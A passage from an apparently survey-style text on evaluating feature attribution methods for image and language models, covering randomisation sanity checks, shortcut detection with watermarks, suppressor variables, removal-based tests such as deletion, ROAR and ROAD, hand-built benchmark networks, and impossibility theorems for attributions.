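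One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. It includes the factor

- (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A program that ignored the model and drew random dots would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so part of their success may come from the noise.

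Another reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, and every value in the first is at least ten times any value in the second. If the first group contributes a positive amount under random weights, the second has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much.

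Randomising a layer of a ResNet can leave the output largely unchanged, because skip connections carry activations past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map, not to rank methods by the size of the change. This seems right, but it doesn't address the finding that some methods give two classes the same map in a fully trained network, with no randomisation. The blurring test doesn't address it either, since a map that doesn't depend on the class can still highlight the only object in the picture.

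*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and compares the complexity of the trained network's map with that of a fully random network's map. *REPEAT* (2024), which uses Efficient MPRT, explains that a large positive value is good because it means the random network's map is more complex. But a map could depend on the weights without becoming more complex when they are randomised. For example, it could move from one object to another of the same size.

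*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both repaired versions to Grad-CAM at different stages of training. The values were zero or very small throughout, and the paper concludes that these tests don't suit Grad-CAM.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In its example, a simple classifier used the activations of a BERT network with random weights to predict, with some success, whether a film review was positive. A similar result for a trained BERT would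 therefore be weak evidence that training had taught it about sentiment.

The paper proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis, the result to expect if training made no difference. Suppose 60% of the total score in the trained network's map falls on the dog. A researcher could randomise the network 20 times, compute a map each time and count how many put at least 60% on the dog. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 21. If no map reaches 60%, the p-value is 0.048, and the result is unlikely to come from the architecture and the image alone. If four maps reach it, the p-value is 0.24, and the 60% is weak evidence that training affected the map.

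This avoids one of Binder and colleagues' objections. Noisy maps differ from one another, so they easily pass a test based on similarity, but they put no more of their score on the dog than the random networks' maps do. Researchers can also make the null hypothesis more specific by randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained network, depending on which effect of training they want to isolate.

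The paper calls beating a random network "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and all of them could pass the test. Passing shows that a map depends on the trained model, not that its scores are correct. For example, a method that reversed the sign of every gradient would respond to random weights exactly as the gradient does, but it would be wrong about the direction of every effect. To check correctness, researchers need images in which they know what each feature contributes, which is why a 2026 experiment used watermarks.

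## Do the scores show what the model learned?

The best-known success of attribution methods also involves a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network. The other used an older technique that summarises small patches of a photograph as a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and passes it to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

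On one horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Apparently nobody had noticed the watermarks in the years that researchers had used the collection as a benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. They named this kind of behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

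This case is often cited as evidence that attributions reveal shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The map identified the watermark as a possible shortcut, but the edited pictures showed that the classifier depended on it. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) relied more on the map. It trained VGG16 on the same collection and took the high relevance of a watermark in one horse photograph as confirmation of the shortcut. But Lapuschkin and colleagues' network, trained on a later version of the collection, did not depend on the watermark, so the map alone is weak evidence that VGG16 did.

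### Helpful features that carry no information

Suppressors, which help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature, also complicate the search for shortcuts. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study them in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, using a classification problem with a target of 1 or −1. The first feature, x₁, is the target plus noise, and the second, x₂, is the noise alone. The best linear model has weights of 1 and −1, so it subtracts the noise and recovers the target exactly.

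| Target | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output, x₁ − x₂ | Output if x₂ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Gradient times input gives x₂ a score of −3 in both rows, although the rows belong to different classes. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, guessing the class from the sign of x₁ alone is wrong 31% of the time, and subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes all the errors.

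Real suppressors rarely contain exactly the same noise as the informative feature. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, Wilming and colleagues show that the best weights have the ratio

- w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the highest-ranked features therefore doesn't remove the suppressor.

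*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* describes a realistic hypothetical case in which a model predicts a person's cognitive ability from the strength of two brain connections. The second measurement reflects only head motion in the scanner, which also distorts the first. A researcher who reads the model's weights would wrongly conclude that both connections are strongly related to ability.

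### Must an important feature be informative?

In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a mental function originates. A large weight on a region that only helps to cancel noise could mislead the surgeon badly.

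Their remedy, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the table's example, the output always equals the target, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Wilming and colleagues found that a few other methods, all of which use statistics from the training data, also give the suppressor a score of zero. The rest, including integrated gradients and SHAP, give it a nonzero score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data containing suppressors.

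This research relies on the earlier rule that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association with the target. The opposing view is that x₂ deserves its score because the model can pick the wrong class without it, as the table's last column shows. Chen and colleagues think scores that are true to the model are best for most uses of explanations.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer may want this information to remove unused features. But they argue that other people need to know more. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. It may be using sex to predict job performance, or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. A regulator would want to distinguish these cases, but a non-zero score is consistent with both.

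But association alone can't identify a shortcut either. In the horse photographs, the watermark was associated with the target regardless of which classifier was used. Pattern would probably give the watermark a positive score even for the neural network, because it appears mainly with horses and the network recognises horses. Yet removing the watermark hardly affected that network. Haufe and colleagues call their rule necessary but not sufficient, so someone looking for a shortcut has to establish both that the feature predicts the target in the training data and that the model depends on it.

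### Cats, dogs and watermarks

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions respond to what a watermark meant during training. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a pale, translucent watermark.
- Balanced: half of the images of each animal have it.
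- No watermark: none of the images have it.

For each version, they trained a small convolutional network 25 times, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
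|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks trained on confounded images did best when the watermark still indicated a dog and much worse when it didn't, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were the epsilon and alpha-beta versions of LRP, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP estimates an average similar to the one in integrated gradients, using randomly chosen points between the baseline and the image. Deconvolution resembles guided backpropagation, but passes back positive values whether or not the unit was on. They also applied an edge detector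 for comparison.

They dropped the signs of the scores and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average score of all pixels. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels scored twice as high as the average pixel. If scores mainly reflected information about the class, this ratio should be clearly highest for the confounded networks. These are the averages for cat photographs with the watermark:

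| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

For the same photographs without the watermark, the five methods' ratios were between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore stood out in every kind of network, most of all in those trained without one. Placing it at random positions gave similar results.

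Across all three kinds of training, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network's training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the image and depend little on the model.

Training did affect the scores, even though the percentages are small. With alpha-beta LRP, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the ratio by 1.10 in the confounded networks, about 40% more than the 0.79 in the balanced ones. With integrated gradients, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. A researcher could detect such differences by comparing many maps from both kinds of network. Someone with a few maps from one network couldn't make that comparison, and would see a bright watermark whichever kind of network it was.

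Watermarks also affected the outputs of the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 89.8% to 84.7% on the confounded test images. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what affected the output, even though the network learned nothing about watermarks in training. A highlighted watermark can mean either that the network learned a shortcut or that it never learned to ignore an unfamiliar mark.

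### Bright pixels and missing signs

Three of the five methods (integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and epsilon LRP) in effect multiply a kind of slope by the pixel's value, and black pixels had a value of zero. These methods therefore tend to give high scores to a pale watermark on a darker photograph, even if the slopes there are ordinary. Clark and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the newly trained networks performed about as well as before.

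Suppose a watermark pixel has brightness 0.9, its neighbour has brightness 0.4, and the slope for both has size 2. With the usual encoding, their scores have sizes 1.8 and 0.8. With the reversed encoding, the stored values are 0.1 and 0.6, so the sizes become 0.2 and 1.2, and the watermark now ranks below its neighbour.

The experiment gave much the same result. With reversed colours, adding the watermark lowered its ratio for Gradient SHAP and epsilon LRP in all three kinds of network, and for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced ones. The ratio fell even in networks that had learned the shortcut. Deconvolution and alpha-beta LRP generally still gave the watermark higher scores, as the edge detector did.

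So the experiment's results partly reflect the known problem with a fixed baseline, which a user of integrated gradients could reduce by choosing a different baseline. Clark and colleagues used default settings and one standard type of network, as many users would, but they didn't test plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME or RISE. Their results therefore can't establish that every attribution method mainly follows brightness or edges.

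Dropping the signs may also have hidden the difference the experiment was meant to detect. Suppose four watermark pixels have scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2 for "dog" in a network that uses the watermark as a clue. In a network that cancels the watermark out, they might be 3, −3, 2 and −2. The sizes add up to 10 in both cases, but the signed scores add up to 10 in the first and 0 in the second. We can't tell from the published ratios whether the confounded and balanced networks differed in this way.

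Keeping the signs would be a fairer test of what the methods can do, although many heatmaps drop them too. If the watermark can be added or removed, comparing the network's outputs with and without it is a simpler way to find out what it does, and requires no attribution method.

### A shortcut that covers the whole image

In their second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and varied the lightness of whole images. They stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded collection, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced collection, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a third collection, every image had the same distribution of lightness.

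This shortcut was stronger. The confounded networks had an AUROC of 96.8% on confounded images but 64.3% on balanced ones, whereas the balanced networks scored about 89% on both. For the confounded networks, darkness indicated an animal as reliably as brightness indicated a vehicle, so if attributions reflected the shortcut, lightness should receive a larger share of the total score in both darkened and brightened images.

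For four of the five methods, the share rose in brightened images and fell in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The exception was deconvolution, whose scores for lightness rose in both darkened and brightened images for the confounded networks and did not noticeably change for the other two kinds. A method that detects the shortcut should behave this way, although the effect was slight. A weak shortcut can't fully explain why the scores depended so little on training in the watermark experiment, since most of the methods also missed this much stronger shortcut.

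### When a bright region is evidence of a shortcut

The Fisher vector classifier is still a convincing case, because removing the watermark changed the prediction and adding it to a different picture produced the expected mistake. Its map also differed from the neural network's map of the same photograph, which would be surprising if LRP only highlighted conspicuous marks. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which may explain some of the difference.

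A bright region can therefore suggest a shortcut to test, and comparing many maps can make such suggestions more useful. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps automatically with a procedure called SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis). It revealed that their neural network was using the borders added to make aeroplane photographs square, which they had missed when inspecting the maps by eye. These borders often continued a plain blue sky. When the researchers changed how the borders were filled, the network's output changed strongly.

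A map without a bright region is weak evidence that the network uses no shortcut. With reversed colours, three methods gave lower scores to a watermark that the confounded networks had learned to use. A missing watermark also made those networks more likely to predict a cat, but the maps gave roughly average scores to the empty spot where it would have been.

Whether a shortcut matters also depends on where the model will be used. Clark and colleagues point out that some indirect associations are stable. For example, a genetic condition may cause both a patient's symptoms and a visible change in a brain scan. A model could reasonably use the scan to predict the diagnosis, although the change doesn't cause the symptoms. A photographer's watermark predicts horses only while that photographer keeps photographing horses, and a map of pixel scores can't show how long that will last.

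## Testing attributions by removing inputs

Removing the watermark showed that the Fisher vector classifier depended on it. Researchers can test any map in a similar way. If the map is accurate, removing the pixels with the highest scores should change the output more than removing others. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, wanted such a test because researchers usually compared maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is right about the classifier, even though the road is outside the box.

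### Deletion and insertion

They proposed two scores:

- Deletion: set the pixels to zero in order of importance, highest first, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. Lower is better, because a good map makes the probability fall early.
- Insertion: start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order. Higher is better.

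Deletion uses black pixels because a good classifier can often make up for a small blurred area from its surroundings.

We can compute both scores for the function used earlier to compare methods, f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at (1, 1, 1). Both tests remove an input by setting it to zero. The output is 1 unless both x₁ and x₂ are removed, and x₃ has no effect.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
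|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The first ranking is correct and does best on both tests. The second puts the irrelevant input ahead of x₂, an error that only the deletion test detects. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't measure whether the scores have the right size. A map with scores of 9, 8 and 7 would do as well as one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

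In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages for ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet50: deletion | ResNet50: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding grey square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE scored best in every column, but it ran the model four to eight times as often as LIME. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 was 0.0034, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across three runs of RISE.

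### Retraining without the pixels

Removing pixels from a photograph creates an input unlike those the network was trained on, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar and not because content is missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that the altered photographs still contained most of the information but the original network couldn't use it.

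Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Use the original network to compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
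4. Do this five times and average the results.

A good map should reduce accuracy more than random removal does. Hooker and colleagues tested ImageNet, a collection of food photographs and a collection of bird photographs. These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels, so lower is better:

| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
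| Random choice | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on the food photographs, where the new network reached 83.1% accuracy, almost as high as with nothing removed. The methods in the last two rows use gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

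The rankings for the basic methods kept the signs, so pixels with large negative scores came last and stayed in the image. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score, the basic methods did slightly better than random choice. The worse-than-random result therefore applies only to signed rankings, and the sign of a gradient was already known to depend on context in ImageNet photographs.

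Retraining also means that ROAR tests whether a new network can still recognise the class without the removed pixels, whereas deletion tests how the original network responds when they are missing. ROAR is therefore closer to testing whether scores are true to the data than whether they are true to the model.

In their demonstration of ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. They removed the other twelve first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, the linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began to remove the informative four, and they count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features contained noise from a common source, so the original model could use the twelve as suppressors, cancelling the noise in the informative four. Removing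 them therefore harmed that model. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the informative four alone, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the original model depended on the other twelve.

### Redundant pixels and revealing masks

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a new network can often use one in place of another that was removed. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) describes an extreme case in which ROAR can't tell rankings apart. All the features are positive for one class and negative for the other, so any single remaining feature is enough to identify the class.

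Redundancy in photographs favours maps whose high scores form a compact block. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs. With half of each image removed, a new network reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, although neither method uses any information from a model.

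Blurring a map improved its ROAR result in 76 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, even though blurring makes the high scores more compact without adding information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect, where smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. Compactness may also partly explain the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues observed tended to remove whole objects.

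Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to prove that a map can lose all information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Half of the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and a faithful map marks the pixel its model relies on. When that is the second pixel, removing it leaves the label readable from the first. If we replace every map with one that marks the first pixel, the label is never readable after removal and the score improves, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

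One remedy for redundancy is to recompute the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) does this for text. On a set of diabetes medical records, gradients and gradient times input passed the repeated test but not the original ROAR. The paper concludes that a poor result on that original test doesn't prove a map unfaithful.

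The shape of the holes can also reveal the correct class, which distorts the score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

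They tested whether this happens with real photographs by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

To make the removed pixels hard to detect, they replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. If a neighbour is missing too, they solve for both values together. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The new fill made the two rankings more consistent, raising their correlation from −0.01 with a fixed fill colour to 0.61.

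The new fill also made retraining less necessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings of methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out retraining and call the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate integrated gradients, while ROAR took more than an hour.

Consistent rankings can still share a bias. In Song and colleagues' tests, blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD works only for images, because its fill relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak in another way, by matching the training images to the test images with masks that don't depend on the class or the attribution method. Sarpong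 and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. That is an advantage over deletion, but the random rectangle shows that a method can do well on ROAR without any connection to the model.

### Judging a masking method by masking

Like the deletion test, RISE blackens pixels and records the class probability, so its good performance on the test is unsurprising. Methods based on noise likewise do best when a test adds noise.

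Two methods published in 2026 produce explanations by directly optimising the curves used to test them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce the maps. For each training image, they pick a random number k, keep the k pixels with the highest scores, and replace the rest with black, blur or noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the class probability, while keeping the classifier fixed.

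They combined the two curves by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Their method, Ra-NEM, averaged 0.494 over four ImageNet classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds to produce a map, while RISE took 12.8. On VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

A top score shows that, with the chosen fill, removing the pixels the map ranks highest quickly lowers the class probability, and restoring them quickly raises it. This describes how the classifier responds to damaged images. The pixels that lower the probability most when blackened may not be the ones the classifier relied on in the intact photograph.

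Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn to Rank* that if they optimised single pixels, the map-drawing network might learn to exploit quirks of the classifier's architecture. They therefore rank square regions during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. This makes the quirks harder to exploit, but they accept that the two scores remain proxies for the quality of an explanation.

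Møller and colleagues argue that the curves are a reasonable target because many explanations are meant to identify a small set of pixels that preserves the output. They also report that Ra-NEM's maps change the least when the image is slightly altered, and that the maps depend on the trained weights. In a third test, changing ResNet50's label required blackening 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM, compared with 24.2% with RISE. But this test again replaces pixels with black, so it adds little independent evidence.

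The fill also affects the size of the advantage. On ConvNeXt, another image classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 and RISE 0.267 with black pixels. With blur, the scores were 0.261 and 0.198, which reduced Ra-NEM's lead from 0.199 to 0.063.

Even a map with a perfect score can be an incomplete explanation, because a single ranking of patches may not be able to describe the model. Suppose a classifier's output is 1 if patches B and C are both visible, 0.6 if A is visible without both of them, and 0 otherwise. A is the best single patch, but the best pair is B and C. The ranking A, B, C has an insertion score of 0.57 and B, C, A has 0.50, so the map with the best score puts A first and doesn't show that B and C are enough without it. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real models probably don't satisfy the condition that would rule this out.

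### Keeping the same share of a text

Deleting words from a sentence also produces unfamiliar inputs. One proposed remedy for language models treats each token's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. The method sets the internal representations of dropped tokens to zero and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. The change should be small when the method keeps high-scoring tokens, which tests sufficiency, and large when it drops them, which tests comprehensiveness.

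Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design favors methods that give higher scores, because they keep more words and so preserve the output better even if they choose the words badly. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089.

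Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.36 for two tokens keep 50% of the text on average, while their square roots, 0.8 and 0.6, keep 70%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

Huang and Chan tested eight methods and random scores on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with five text datasets. Random scores now came last for sufficiency on both models, as they should, but for comprehensiveness they still beat or tied three of the eight methods on each model. The methods' advantage over random scores appeared only when more than about half of the text was kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context than that or the methods put the most important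 words in the wrong order.

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, had the highest average comprehensiveness score on both models. But on one model, its lead came entirely from a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40, compared with less than 0.8 on every other dataset. Without that dataset, three older methods had higher averages. Controlling the share of text makes the comparison fairer, but the zeroed representations still differ from anything the model normally receives.

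### Networks with a known answer

If researchers build the network themselves, they know which inputs matter and don't have to infer it from removal. The colour-counting network used earlier to test LIME was built this way. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. They found no errors when they tested the networks on millions of real molecules. If a map highlights other atoms, the reason can't be a hidden shortcut in the model.

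They measured how often an atom from the group scores higher than an atom outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Each network came in two versions that make the same decisions. In one, the output is the strongest signal from any atom, while in the other it levels off at 1. These are the averages over all 14 networks:

| Method | Strongest signal | Levels off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
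| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The gradient methods fell to chance in the second version because of saturation. The zeros they returned are correct slopes, but they don't show which atoms the decision depends on.

Integrated gradients did best in the second version but sometimes gave credit to the wrong atoms. For one of the 14 groups, its ranking was imperfect in about 15% of molecules. The cause lies on the path from the baseline, where atoms are only partly present. A small function reproduces the effect. Let m be an atom that matters and n its neighbour:

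- f(m, n) = min(1, m(1 + n))

In a real molecule each atom is either present (1) or absent (0), and the output equals m whatever n is. But halfway along the path, m and n are both 0.5 and the output is 0.75, compared with 0.5 without n. The slope for n is positive until the output reaches 1, so integrated gradients gives n a score of 0.19 and m a score of 0.81. Shapley values use only atoms that are fully present or absent, so they give n a score of zero.

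Matuszek and colleagues used this to build a network that defeats integrated gradients. The network detects its group of atoms as reliably as the original, but extra layers repeatedly mix in signals from neighbouring atoms that have no effect on the decision. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although the average score was still 0.97. The axiom of implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks agree on every real molecule but not on the partly present atoms along the integration path.

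Matuszek and colleagues also built a network, with more conventional layers, that looks for fluorine together with a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. No method ranked the atoms perfectly in more than 3 of 9,999 molecules. Integrated gradients missed the oxygen because this network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, the same as the baseline. Matuszek and colleagues don't know how often trained networks have such features, and they warn against using their benchmark to declare one method better than another. The benchmark is useful for tracing a wrong score to the weights that produced it.

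## What can be concluded from an attribution

Removal tests evaluate a map as a whole, but people who read a score usually want to draw a specific conclusion from it. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist whether a watermark on the X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine when a score is enough to answer such questions.

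### The question as a test

They treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For the applicant, the null hypothesis is that the output rises with income, and the alternative is that it falls. The user looks only at the attribution and then rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Two numbers describe how good the user's rule is:

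- Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true.

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guess gives two numbers that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule can do better if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are:

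- specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are several, lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour near the input combined with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption.

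### Same score, opposite slopes

The proof fixes the model near the input and then bends it elsewhere until the score takes whatever value we want. Suppose a feature has the value 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 1 and 3. Here are three models:

- falls, then rises: 1 + |x − 1|
- rises, then falls: 3 − |x − 1|
- constant: 2

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Score at 2 | Slope at 2 |
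|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, then rises | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises, then falls | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. The score is therefore 0 for all three models, although at the input one model's output is increasing, another's is decreasing and the third's is flat. A rule that rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when the score is 0 does so for all three models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

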